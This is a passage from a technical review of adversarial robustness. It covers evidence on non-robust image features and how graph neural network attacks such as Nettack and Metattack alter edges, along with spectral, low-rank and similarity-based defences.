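The shifted version again gives the better evidence, because leaked robust features can't inflate its accuracy. On ImageNet-9, accuracy on the rebuilt images was about twice chance, which supports the hypothesis, but on CIFAR-10 it was barely above chance.

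Another possible explanation for the result is that adversarial training leaves some non-robust features in the network. Rebuilding an image from that network would then copy those features too, whether or not they belong to anything visible. Crawford and colleagues found that a model can relearn non-robust features from the robust dataset, which fits either explanation.

Springer and colleagues also compared how widely networks share features. A standard network correctly classified 79.9% of test images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust network (limit 1/16), but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another standard network. A network trained to resist changes of length 0.5 scored 9.9% on the images from the standard network, no better than guessing. Standard networks therefore seem to share more features with a slightly robust network than with each other. One explanation is that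 a visible object has many fragile parts that predict its class equally well, and each standard network learns a different selection of them.

### When fine detail misleads a model

A useful feature predicts the label on average, so it can still point to the wrong class in some unmodified images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. They compared standard models with adversarially trained ones of the same architecture. For one pair of ResNet-50s, the results on clean images were:

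| Models that classified the image correctly | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both | 66.1% |
| Only the standard model | 10.0% |
| Only the robust model | 4.3% |
| Neither | 19.6% |

The share of images that only the robust model got right was between 4.3% and 5.0% in the six pairs of their main comparison, and between 3.1% and 5.3% across all 17 pairs they tried. They call these images "jammed" because they think non-robust features lead the standard model to the wrong answer, while the robust model doesn't use those features. This is compatible with the 2019 account, because the standard model is still 5.7 percentage points more accurate overall.

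A low-pass filter seems to support the theory, but it also lowered accuracy on other images. With a cutoff of 50 on spectra of 224 × 224 frequencies, the standard ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from zero, but its accuracy on the images that both models had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. With a stricter cutoff of 30, the standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 23.7% of the images that it alone had got right before filtering.

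Part of this comes from how the study chose the images. The standard model gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so changing the images can only raise its accuracy on them. Many jammed images may be ones it gets wrong by a narrow margin, and any two models will disagree about some of those. Comparing two standard models would show how much disagreement to expect, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

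Their other results fit the idea of close calls. On the jammed images, the standard ResNet-50 gave its wrong answer an average probability of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for its answers on the images that only it got right. When they cropped 2% from the edges and resized the pictures, which leaves nearly all the fine detail in place, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images (about a third) left the set and 873 others joined it. Some of the 738 may have left because the robust model now failed, but evidently changes other than removing high frequencies can also easily disturb the standard model's errors on these images.

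The next experiment tested whether the fine detail in a jammed image is enough by itself to produce the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both models had classified correctly. The combined image received the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they recombined a jammed image's own high and low frequencies, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases, so the splitting did not cause the low rate.

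They concluded that fine detail misleads the model only when it lines up with the right coarse structure. The experiment rules out a high-frequency pattern that forces one label on any picture, but not one that adds the same small amount to a class score on every picture. Suppose the coarse content of a husky photograph gives "husky" a score of 5.0 and "malamute" 4.8, and the fine detail adds 0.5 to "malamute", so the model gets the picture wrong. On a photograph of a teapot, with scores of 9 for "teapot" and 1 for "malamute", the same 0.5 would not change the predicted label. Measuring how much the wrong class's score rises in the combined picture would distinguish this explanation from theirs.

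In both cases, a frequency band is a poor choice of feature. The same high frequencies can determine the label of one picture and have no effect on the label of another. Low frequencies can be just as vulnerable to attack, and similar patterns can consist of different frequencies. A feature in the 2019 sense is a function of the whole image, and knowing which frequencies it uses isn't enough to tell whether an allowed change can reverse it.

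### Medical images and corrupted images

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the relabelling test on five medical datasets from MedMNIST, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound. They used random targets and 32 × 32 pixel images, and changed each pixel by at most 4/255. They averaged accuracy over the classes so that common classes would not dominate.

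The models trained on relabelled images did well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST (two classes of chest X-ray), where guessing would give 50%. These datasets had no shifted version, so some of this accuracy could come from leaked robust features, though leakage on CIFAR-10 accounted for far less accuracy than the models reached on PathMNIST.

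The study also measured the cost of avoiding non-robust features. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, but raised it on most of the datasets when the test images were noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted:

| Dataset | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

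PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Mouton and colleagues point out that they tested only convolutional networks on small images, and that training on varied images might have made the standard models less sensitive to corruption. Adversarial training also changes more than which features a model uses, so the differences only roughly measure what non-robust features contribute.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small pixel changes, can make it less accurate on some other kinds of corruption. In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on foggy ones from 90.0% to 72.6%. They found that adversarial training makes a model depend more on low frequencies, and fog mostly changes low frequencies.

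The test gave a mostly negative result in another application. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained small models to tell drones from everything else. New models trained on the strongest adversarial examples did no better than chance on the original test images, though they did better when the attack was smaller. The strongest attack could change each pixel by half of the full brightness range, far more than in the other studies, because weaker attacks had little effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about features that a small change can reverse.

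### Training without labels

Li and colleagues argued that a feature which helps only models trained on labelled images is a shortcut rather than a real feature of the images. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the 2019 methods. They trained networks on them with labels and with the three label-free methods from their transfer experiments: contrastive learning (matching altered copies), masked image modelling (filling in hidden parts) and diffusion (removing noise). They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, tested it on ordinary images, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on the original images.

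The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust dataset. On TinyImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with labels and 0.141 with diffusion.

The gap is large, but the label-free methods were trained on tasks where the faint patterns are of little use. A change too small to see barely helps a network fill in missing parts of a picture, even if that change predicts the label perfectly. The visible content does help, but in these images it doesn't match the labels. The result therefore shows a limit to how general the features are, but it doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as correlation with the label.

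Label-free methods learn their own fragile patterns. Li and colleagues also adjusted random noise until a label-free network responded to it as it would to a particular photograph, then trained new networks on the resulting images. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%.

| Network that supplied the patterns | New network: with labels | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
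|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of patterns helped most under the kind of training it came from, though the margin was tiny for masked images. The noise contained no visible object to compete with the patterns, so such competition can't be the only reason they fail to transfer to other kinds of training.

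## How attackers change edges and what the changes have in common

Adversarial changes to a graph are easier to interpret than adversarial noise in an image. Each change adds or removes one edge between two nodes whose classes and attributes are known. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in the edges that attacks change. Much of this work uses two early attacks, Nettack and Metattack.

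### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack in 2018 to make a model misclassify one chosen node. The attacker first trains a simplified two-layer GCN without the function σ. It computes each node's class scores as the product Â²XW, where X holds the node attributes and W the trained weights. For a target node v of class c, Nettack tries to raise

max over c′ ≠ c of [Â²XW](v, c′) − [Â²XW](v, c).

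If this value is positive, the simplified model gives a wrong class the highest score. Nettack computes the value for each allowed change, makes the change that raises it most, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Only nodes within two steps of the target affect the target's scores, so each calculation is short.

An attack on an image would follow the gradient, but Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient was often a poor predictor of the real effect of adding or removing a whole edge, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

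They tested Nettack on nodes that the simplified model had classified correctly. The budget was the target's number of links plus two. They then retrained a full GCN on each altered graph, and the table gives the share of targets it still classified correctly. Cora-ML is a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, with no attributes.

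| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, changing only some of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, changing the target directly | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Having many links gave little protection. Only 5% of targets with 100 or more links survived the direct attack, compared with 0.3% of those with at most five. But the attacker was allowed more changes for targets with more links, so well-connected targets also received many more false links.

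### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, described an attack that lowers a model's accuracy on the whole graph. Metattack is a poisoning attack that treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure. The program trains a simplified GCN for 100 steps and then works backwards through all of them to find g(u, v), the rate at which the trained model's loss would rise if the entry a(u, v) of the adjacency matrix increased. Each pair of nodes gets the score

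g(u, v) · (1 − 2a(u, v)).

The second factor is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score means flipping the entry should do damage. Metattack flips the entry with the highest score, retrains, and repeats. The attacker doesn't know the classes of the unlabelled nodes, so it uses a model's predictions instead.

Changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, the GCN then did worse than a simple classifier that used only the words in each paper, so the edges, which had improved accuracy before the attack, now reduced it.

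Metattack does not fit the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature well, because that definition concerns a fixed function whose input changes. In one experiment, Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to alter a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML. A model trained on the clean graph was 83% accurate on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. A model trained on the altered graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. The attack damaged training but barely disturbed the features of a model that was already trained.

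Later attacks have overtaken Metattack. In their benchmark paper, *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave it as an example of attacks that were too weak or transferred too poorly to separate good defences from bad ones.

### Links between unlike nodes

Wu and colleagues compared several attacks on citation networks, including Nettack. All of them tended to add edges rather than remove them, and to link the target to nodes whose classes and attributes differed from its own. Wu and colleagues compared attributes using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

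This suggested a simple defence, which is to delete, before training, every edge between papers that share no words. Under Nettack, the defence raised accuracy on 40 attacked nodes from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. On the clean Cora-ML graph, it lowered overall accuracy only from 80.9% to 80.7%.

The GCN's response to neighbours with no shared words therefore adds almost nothing to its accuracy on clean data, although an attacker can exploit it. In the terms that Engstrom and colleagues used for images, the model is sensitive to these neighbours but doesn't rely on them, so deleting the edges is closer to fixing a bug than to giving up a useful feature. But the GCN still misclassified two in five targets on Cora-ML after the edges were deleted, and an attacker who knew the rule could choose nodes of another class that share one word with the target. The defence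 can't remove the whole weakness if the model is also influenced by neighbours that look plausible.

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* argues that dissimilar nodes do more harm because, among false neighbours with the same number of links, those unlike the target disturb its weighted sum more than those like it.

How selective are the attacks, though? Zügner and Günnemann sorted Metattack's changes to Cora-ML by whether the two nodes shared a class:

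| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

By class alone, Metattack's choices of edges to add and remove are hard to tell from random ones. About 88% of the added edges join papers of different classes, but Cora-ML has seven classes, and if they were equally common, about 86% of randomly chosen pairs would differ in class too. About 80% of the removed edges had joined papers of the same class, which is close to the share among all edges in Cora.

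A baseline called DICE supports this reading. It uses the true classes of all nodes to remove random edges within classes and add random edges between them. Each change lowers homophily, yet with the same budget DICE raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added edges with ordinary ones on three measures: the number of links each endpoint had, the distance between the endpoints, and the number of shortest paths through the edge. They found only slight tendencies and left open why the changes were so destructive.

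### Homophily and the number of links

Nettack is more selective. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved when an attack on a single node has to cross classes. Their model makes strong assumptions:

- A node's attributes depend only on its class, and they point towards that class by the same amount for every node.
- Each node has a share h of neighbours in its own class, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes.
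- All nodes near the target have the same number of links, d.
- The GNN has two layers and is linear, and the attacker changes one edge after training.
- The GNN classifies the node at the other end of that edge correctly.

Suppose that h is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so that linked nodes share a class at least as often as chance would predict. The first theorem states that an attacker can then raise the loss on the target only by making the graph more heterophilous, either by adding a link to another class or by removing one within the class. A change at the target itself also does more damage than a change further away. However, many changes that make the graph more heterophilous do no damage.

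If h is below 1/C, the answer depends on how many links the two nodes have. A target with C − 2 links or fewer is still vulnerable only to changes that increase heterophily. For a target with more links, the same holds as long as the other node has fewer than

(d + 2)(C − 1) / (d − C + 2)

links. Above that number, and if h is low enough, the direction reverses and the attacker has to link the target to a node of its own class.

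In a graph with five classes, the threshold for a target with 20 links is 22 × 4 / 17, or about 5.2. If the attacker connects the target to a node with five links or fewer, that node needs to be from a different class. If the node has 20 links and h is below 0.12, it needs to be from the same class. This happens because a GNN represents a well-connected node mainly by its neighbours. In a strongly heterophilous graph, those neighbours mostly belong to other classes, so a link to a node of the target's own class can push the GNN's prediction away from that class.

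Zhu and colleagues tested the theory by using Nettack to change one edge per target in five graphs. FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes, and Snap is a patent network with five classes. The table covers the changes that worked, and all but one of them added an edge.

| Graph | Existing edges within a class | Changes that increased heterophily, by true class | By the class the GCN predicted |
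|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 53.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 13.4% | 64.7% | 100% |

On the three citation networks, all 424 successful changes agreed with the first theorem. Random pairs would have shared a class far more often, so chance does not explain the agreement here. On FB100 and Snap, Nettack almost always picked nodes with only one or two links, for which the theory predicts links across classes. Yet many of its new edges joined nodes of the same true class. In each of those cases, the GCN had misclassified the other node. The attack therefore follows the GCN's predicted classes, which match the true classes only as far as the GCN is accurate.

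### Heterophilous graphs

Other studies report that attacks on heterophilous graphs raise homophily. *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu and Ai, 2024) observed this on Squirrel, a heterophilous benchmark graph. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalised it into a rule that attacks invert the pattern of connections. In its experiments, the Min-Max attack added edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes in homophilous graphs and between nodes with similar attributes in heterophilous ones.

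The figures for Snap show how this can be true even if most of the added edges cross classes. About 35% of Nettack's edges joined nodes of the same class, compared with 13.4% of the existing edges, so adding them raises the graph's homophily. Random edges would raise it too, because with five equally common classes, 20% of random pairs share a class. A rise in homophily is therefore weak evidence that an attacker looks for similar nodes.

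Zhu and Ai proposed a different regularity that might hold for both kinds of graph. On Chameleon, another heterophilous graph, the similarity between two nodes' neighbours' attributes distinguished added edges from normal ones, but the similarity between the nodes' own attributes did not. To compare neighbours, they replaced the table of attributes X with AX, which sums the attributes of each node's neighbours, or with A²X, which goes one step further. By these measures, added edges joined much less similar nodes than normal edges did, both on Chameleon and on the homophilous graph Cora. The difference disappeared after five or ten steps, because repeated summing makes all nodes look alike.

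This makes sense if a GNN on a heterophilous graph learns which kinds of neighbours each class tends to have. A false edge does harm when it connects a node to one from the wrong kind of neighbourhood, whatever the class of that second node. Zhu and Ai also offered a proof, but it is less convincing than the measurements. The proof expresses the change in the attacker's loss as a sum over all pairs of nodes, with weights that depend on the model's errors, and does not compute the effect of adding a single edge.

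GNNs built for heterophilous graphs are vulnerable as well. The accuracy of one such model, GPRGNN, fell from 51.3% to 30.5% on Squirrel when Min-Max changed 25% of the links. Zhu and Ai's model, which passes information between nodes with similar neighbourhoods, stayed more accurate but lost about as many points, falling from 62.2% to 41.5%.

An attack can also leave a graph's homophily almost unchanged. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes such an attack, designed with the help of a language model, that alters both edges and the text attached to nodes. It sharply reduced accuracy on its targets. The attack modified at most 0.26% of the edges, so it could have shifted overall homophily by only about a quarter of a percentage point, even if every changed edge had joined nodes of different classes. Such a small shift makes the attack hard to detect from a graph-wide average, but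 it reveals little about which nodes the attack linked.

### A vote among neighbours

The 2019 definition can now be applied to a simple pattern in a homophilous graph. Suppose there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and a node has three neighbours, each of which shares its class with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Let the feature f be the class of the majority of the neighbours. (A real GNN would have to infer the neighbours' classes from their attributes.) The majority is right if all three neighbours share the node's class or if exactly two do:

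0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The vote is right 89.6% of the time and wrong 10.4% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.896 − 0.104 = 0.792. Now let an attacker add links to nodes of the other class. If a tie counts as 0 and the model then guesses, the results are:

| Links added | Vote correct | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.792 |
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.408 |
| 2 | 51.2% | 0.024 |
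| 3 | 25.6% | −0.488 |
| 4 | 0% | −1 |

With four added links, the true class has at most three votes and the other class at least four, so the vote is always wrong. The vote is therefore a useful, non-robust feature for that budget, and its robust usefulness is already negative with three links. Removing a link within the class reduces the true class's lead by one, just as adding a link across classes does.

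The result depends heavily on the attacker's budget. For a node with 21 neighbours, the vote is right 99.9% of the time, and four false links lower this only to 98.6%. The same kind of pattern is robust for some nodes and non-robust for others. Nettack's budget is the node's number of links plus two, so the attacker can always add enough links to outvote the original neighbours. This makes the vote non-robust under that budget for every node in every graph.

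The non-robust features in a photograph can be too faint for a person to see, whereas the neighbours' vote is the most obvious pattern in a homophilous graph. The vote is fragile because it depends on few neighbours. Four links are also more than the node had to begin with, and the definition doesn't settle whether the node's correct class would survive such a change.

The vote helps to explain why random links did so much less damage than Nettack on Cora-ML. Suppose a node has three neighbours of its own class in a graph with seven classes, and the attacker links it to five random nodes from the other six. The false votes are then split among several classes. If those six classes are equally common, one of them outvotes the true class only about 2% of the time and ties with it about 19% of the time. If the attacker takes all five nodes from one class, that class always wins, five votes to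 three. PolBlogs has only two classes, so false votes can't split, and random links cut accuracy there to 36%, compared with 61% on Cora-ML. The number of classes may not explain the whole difference, because the blogs also have no attributes that could correct a misleading vote.

### Success without a useful pattern

An attack on a GNN can succeed even when there is no useful pattern, like the vote, for it to reverse. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures show this. The researchers ran Nettack as a poisoning attack with a budget equal to each target's number of links. GraphSAGE is a GNN that processes a node's own attributes separately from its neighbours'. The first row gives the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges.

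| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 64.4% | 70.6% | 57.8% |
| GCN, clean | 82.8% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| GCN, attacked | 18.3% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| GraphSAGE, clean | 82.2% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| GraphSAGE, attacked | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.9% |

On Cora, the GCN is much more accurate than the model without edges before the attack, and much less accurate than that model after it. The false links therefore not only hide the information in the true ones but also push the GCN toward wrong predictions, as one would expect if the attack reversed a useful feature.

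On FB100, the GCN does no better than the model without edges, yet the attack cuts its accuracy on the targets from 56.1% to zero. Each figure comes from three sets of 60 targets, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is far too large to be noise. The GCN mixes neighbours into every node's representation whether or not they help, and an attacker can exploit that mixing even where the edges carry hardly any useful information. A successful attack therefore shows that the model is sensitive to edges, but a separate measurement on clean data is needed to show that it relies on them.

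GraphSAGE kept more of its accuracy, which agrees with a third theorem by Zhu and colleagues. In their linear model, if h is above 1/C, a harmful edge change raises the loss by less when the model gives more weight to a node's own attributes. A new edge can't alter those attributes, so the model can still use them to classify the node.

### Trading edges against text

If a model relies on attributes to resist changes to edges, an attacker can change the attributes instead. Lei and colleagues measured this trade-off on ten graphs whose nodes carry text, including citation networks, linked web pages, social networks and shopping sites. They compared ordinary GNNs, GNNs designed to resist attacks, and language models adapted to graphs. The GNNs used RoBERTa to encode the text, and the adapted language models used Mistral-7B.

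In the main edge test, they trained the models on clean data and then attacked the test graph, changing a number of edges equal to 20% of the total. In the text test, they replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with different text written by a language model. They ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks.

Models that resisted attacks on the edges usually did badly against attacks on the text, and vice versa. A language model fine-tuned on the text of each node and its neighbours resisted edge changes better than most of the GNNs designed to do so, but lost much of its accuracy when the text was false. Plain GCNs showed the opposite pattern. LLaGA, a language model that receives the graph as numerical embeddings, behaved more like a GCN. So the difference depends on how a model uses the edges, and using a language model does not by itself make a system more robust.

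GNNGuard, an early defence that ignores links between dissimilar nodes, shows a trade-off between resisting edge changes and resisting false text. With RoBERTa's representations of the text, it was among the best models against edge changes, far better than its reputation, which came from tests with simple word counts. But it did poorly against false text. A node with false text looks unlike its genuine neighbours, so the filter probably discards the links that could have corrected the error.

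These tests differ from the image experiments in two ways. First, replacing a node's entire text is a large change, so the text results measure how much a model relies on text but don't reveal fragile patterns within it. Second, Lei and colleagues computed the edge attacks against a GCN that used word counts, then transferred them to the other models. A language model may have resisted partly because it differs from that GCN.

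Language models were also more vulnerable to poisoning. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes in Citeseer, the fine-tuned language model lost 25% of its accuracy, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%. The GNNs could still use the neighbours' text and the links.

Lei and colleagues then built SFT-auto, a language model trained to recognise text that doesn't belong to a node. If it flags the text, it classifies the node from its neighbours alone. If it doesn't flag the text but more than half of the neighbours are dissimilar to the node, it drops the suspicious neighbours and keeps the text. This gave more balanced results than any of the other models. The same procedure with a GCN in place of the language model worked much worse, mainly because the GCN was bad at spotting false text.

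The size of the trade-off also depends on the dataset. On Pubmed, the text is nearly enough to classify a paper, and neighbours add little to a language model's accuracy. On two product graphs, Computer and Photo, neighbours add a lot. Edge attacks did only minor damage to the more resistant models on Pubmed but still hurt them badly on the product graphs. These models were more vulnerable to edge changes where edges helped them more on clean data. The non-robust-feature account predicts this pattern, which the plain GCN on FB100 did not show.

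## Whether attacks target particular parts of the graph spectrum

Adding a false citation to a citation graph changes one link, but it can disturb patterns that extend over the whole graph. Several groups have sorted these patterns into a spectrum, much as others sorted images into frequencies, and looked for a part that attacks disturb most. If such a part exists, a defence could remove it. It might also contain non-robust features, but showing that would take separate evidence, because an attack can disturb a part of the spectrum that doesn't help predict labels.

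### Graph frequency

The Laplacian of a graph is L = D − A. A is the adjacency matrix, and D has each node's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose every node i gets a number xᵢ, for instance +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Then

xᵀLx = sum over edges (i, j) of (xᵢ − xⱼ)².

The sum is small if linked nodes have similar numbers. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers u that L only rescales, so that Lu = λu. If u has Euclidean length 1, the eigenvalue λ equals the sum above computed for u, so λ measures how quickly u varies along the edges and is called the graph frequency of u. Any list of numbers over the nodes is a weighted sum of eigenvectors, just as any image is a weighted sum of waves.

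A graph of two separate triangles has the frequencies 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. One of the patterns at frequency 0 has the same value at every node. The other, when scaled to length 1, is 1/√6 on one triangle and −1/√6 on the other.

When an edge is added between the triangles, the frequency of the second pattern becomes (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.44. A first-order estimate, which assumes the pattern itself stays the same, gives the squared difference across the new edge, (2/√6)², or about 0.67. Analyses of attacks often use this estimate because it is quick to compute. It is too high here because the new edge also changes the eigenvector, shrinking the values at the edge's two ends to about 0.56 times the values at the other nodes.

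The new edge also raises the highest frequency from 3 to 4.56, so adding a single edge can change both ends of the spectrum. If the triangles are the two classes, the class labels were entirely at frequency 0 before the change. Afterwards, about 94% of the label pattern (measured by squared weights) is at frequency 0.44 and 6% is at 4.56.

Most work on GNNs uses the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), which adjusts for each node's number of links and has frequencies between 0 and 2. If there are two classes and every node has the same number of links, the average normalised frequency of the class labels is 2(1 − h), where h is the share of edges within a class. This average is 0.4 when h = 0.8 and 1.8 when h = 0.1. The class is therefore mostly a low-frequency pattern in homophilous graphs.

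GCNs suit such graphs. The matrix Â in a GCN layer equals the identity minus a normalised Laplacian, computed after linking every node to itself. Without the function σ, each layer therefore multiplies a pattern of frequency λ by 1 − λ. Two layers keep 81% of a pattern at frequency 0.1 and nothing of a pattern at frequency 1. These self-links lower the highest frequencies, so little of the highest-frequency patterns gets through either.

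An attack disturbs a frequency band if it changes the eigenvalues or eigenvectors there. The band contains a non-robust feature only if its patterns also predict the classes of new nodes and an allowed change can reverse that prediction, so changes in eigenvalues alone can't show that a band contains one.

### Singular values of the adjacency matrix

Many defences use a different spectrum, the singular values of the adjacency matrix A. In an undirected graph, these are the absolute values of A's eigenvalues. The rank of A is the number of non-zero singular values, and a low-rank approximation keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero.

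Small singular values of a graph's adjacency matrix don't always correspond to high frequencies, although papers on graph attacks often describe them that way. For example, four nodes connected in a square have graph frequencies 0, 2, 2 and 4. The adjacency matrix has eigenvalues 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the lowest-frequency and highest-frequency patterns both have a singular value of 2. A rank-2 approximation keeps both and drops the two patterns in between.

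### Low-rank defences

The case that attacks target a distinct band of the spectrum began with Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), who found in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* that Nettack affects only the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Their defence, which later papers call GCN-SVD or SVD-GCN, replaces this matrix with a low-rank approximation before training. According to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, keeping only the ten largest singular values removed most of Nettack's damage. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) likewise reports that both Nettack and Metattack raise the rank of the matrix and leave its large singular values alone.

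Pro-GNN, introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), builds on the observation that many real graphs are sparse and have low rank. It alternates between training a GNN and adjusting the edge weights. The loss keeps the adjusted graph close to the original and favors low rank, few edges and similar attributes at linked nodes. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) combines a low-rank approximation with adversarial training. During training, the method changes eigenvalues and eigenvectors instead of individual edges, which avoids a search over edges that are either present or absent.

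A small example shows why false edges might leave large singular values alone. Take two hubs, each linked to 16 other nodes that have no further links. The adjacency matrix has rank 4, and all four non-zero singular values are 4. There are two ways to connect the halves:

| New edge | Largest singular value | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Between two outer nodes | 4.04 | 6 |
| Between the two hubs | 4.53 | 4 |

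The edge between outer nodes hardly changes the large singular values and adds two small ones of 0.93. A rank-4 approximation drops those two, which reduces the false edge's weight from 1 to about 0.13. The approximation fully preserves the edge between the hubs.

Most nodes in a citation network have few links, so randomly placed edges would probably also affect mainly the small singular values. Nettack often picks nodes with few links too, as it did on FB100 and Snap. The effect on small singular values may therefore come from the kind of node Nettack picks rather than from a general property of harmful edges.

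### Low frequencies can be fragile

In 2021, Chang, Rong and colleagues, in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, studied how one edge change affects each frequency of the normalised Laplacian. Their first-order estimate for an added edge between nodes i and j, rewritten in terms of the frequency λ, is

change in λ ≈ (uᵢ − uⱼ)² − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²).

The first term is the squared difference from the triangle example. The second arises because both nodes now have more links, which affects the normalisation. If the pattern has a value of 0.05 or −0.05 at each end of the new edge, the estimate gives:

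| Frequency | Same value at both ends | Opposite values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0005 | +0.0095 |
| 1.9 | −0.0095 | +0.0005 |

An edge between two clusters changes the low frequency 19 times as much as an edge within a cluster does, but it changes the high frequency less. Every band can be changed by some edges. On homophilous graphs, attackers mostly link nodes of different classes, and these links change low-frequency class patterns the most.

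Chang and colleagues derived a "robust interval", a range in which a low frequency is certain to change less than the high frequencies. They tested the lowest quarter of the frequencies in five graphs, using one-edge attacks on 40 nodes per graph. On average, only about 40% of these frequencies fell in the interval.

The theory assumes that all the eigenvectors can have only non-negative entries, which is impossible in a connected graph. The frequency-0 eigenvector of such a graph is positive at every node, so any eigenvector at right angles to it must have both positive and negative entries. But the formula for the change in λ doesn't depend on this assumption, and the formula is enough to show that some edges disturb low frequencies more than high ones.

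Chang and colleagues also proposed a defence that trains a GCN together with a second network, which shares its weights but receives only low-frequency patterns, and learns how strongly to use each one. The table compares a GCN's accuracy under several defences. Nettack changed one edge per target, and the GCN had classified every target correctly before the attack. Metattack attacked the whole graph. The similarity filter, proposed by Wu and colleagues, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes.

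| Defence | Nettack, Cora | Nettack, Citeseer | Metattack, Cora | Metattack, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 42.5% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| Low-rank approximation | 70.0% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 66.4% |
| Similarity filter | 67.5% | 62.5% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Pro-GNN | – | – | 77.3% | 69.3% |
| Low-frequency training | 80.0% | 77.5% | 77.7% | 69.0% |

The low-rank approximation helped a lot against Nettack but added less than two points against Metattack, although both attacks are supposed to have the same spectral signature. Pro-GNN did much better against Metattack, but so did the similarity filter, which doesn't use the spectrum. Much of Pro-GNN's success may therefore come from favoring links between nodes with similar attributes rather than from low rank.

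Chang and colleagues trained the low-frequency network alone on the clean Cora graph. It fitted even the training labels poorly, so they concluded that the remaining frequencies contain useful information. This is weak evidence, because a pattern that helps to fit the training labels may not help on new nodes. They also did not test whether an attacker can reverse whatever the remaining frequencies predict.

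### Adaptive attacks

All of these tests used attacks computed without regard to the defence, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to it. They sorted 49 published defences into types and chose seven popular ones, including the low-rank approximation and Pro-GNN, before running any experiments. They attacked single nodes and whole test sets, before and after training, on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They also retuned each defence, because many did badly with their designers' recommended settings.

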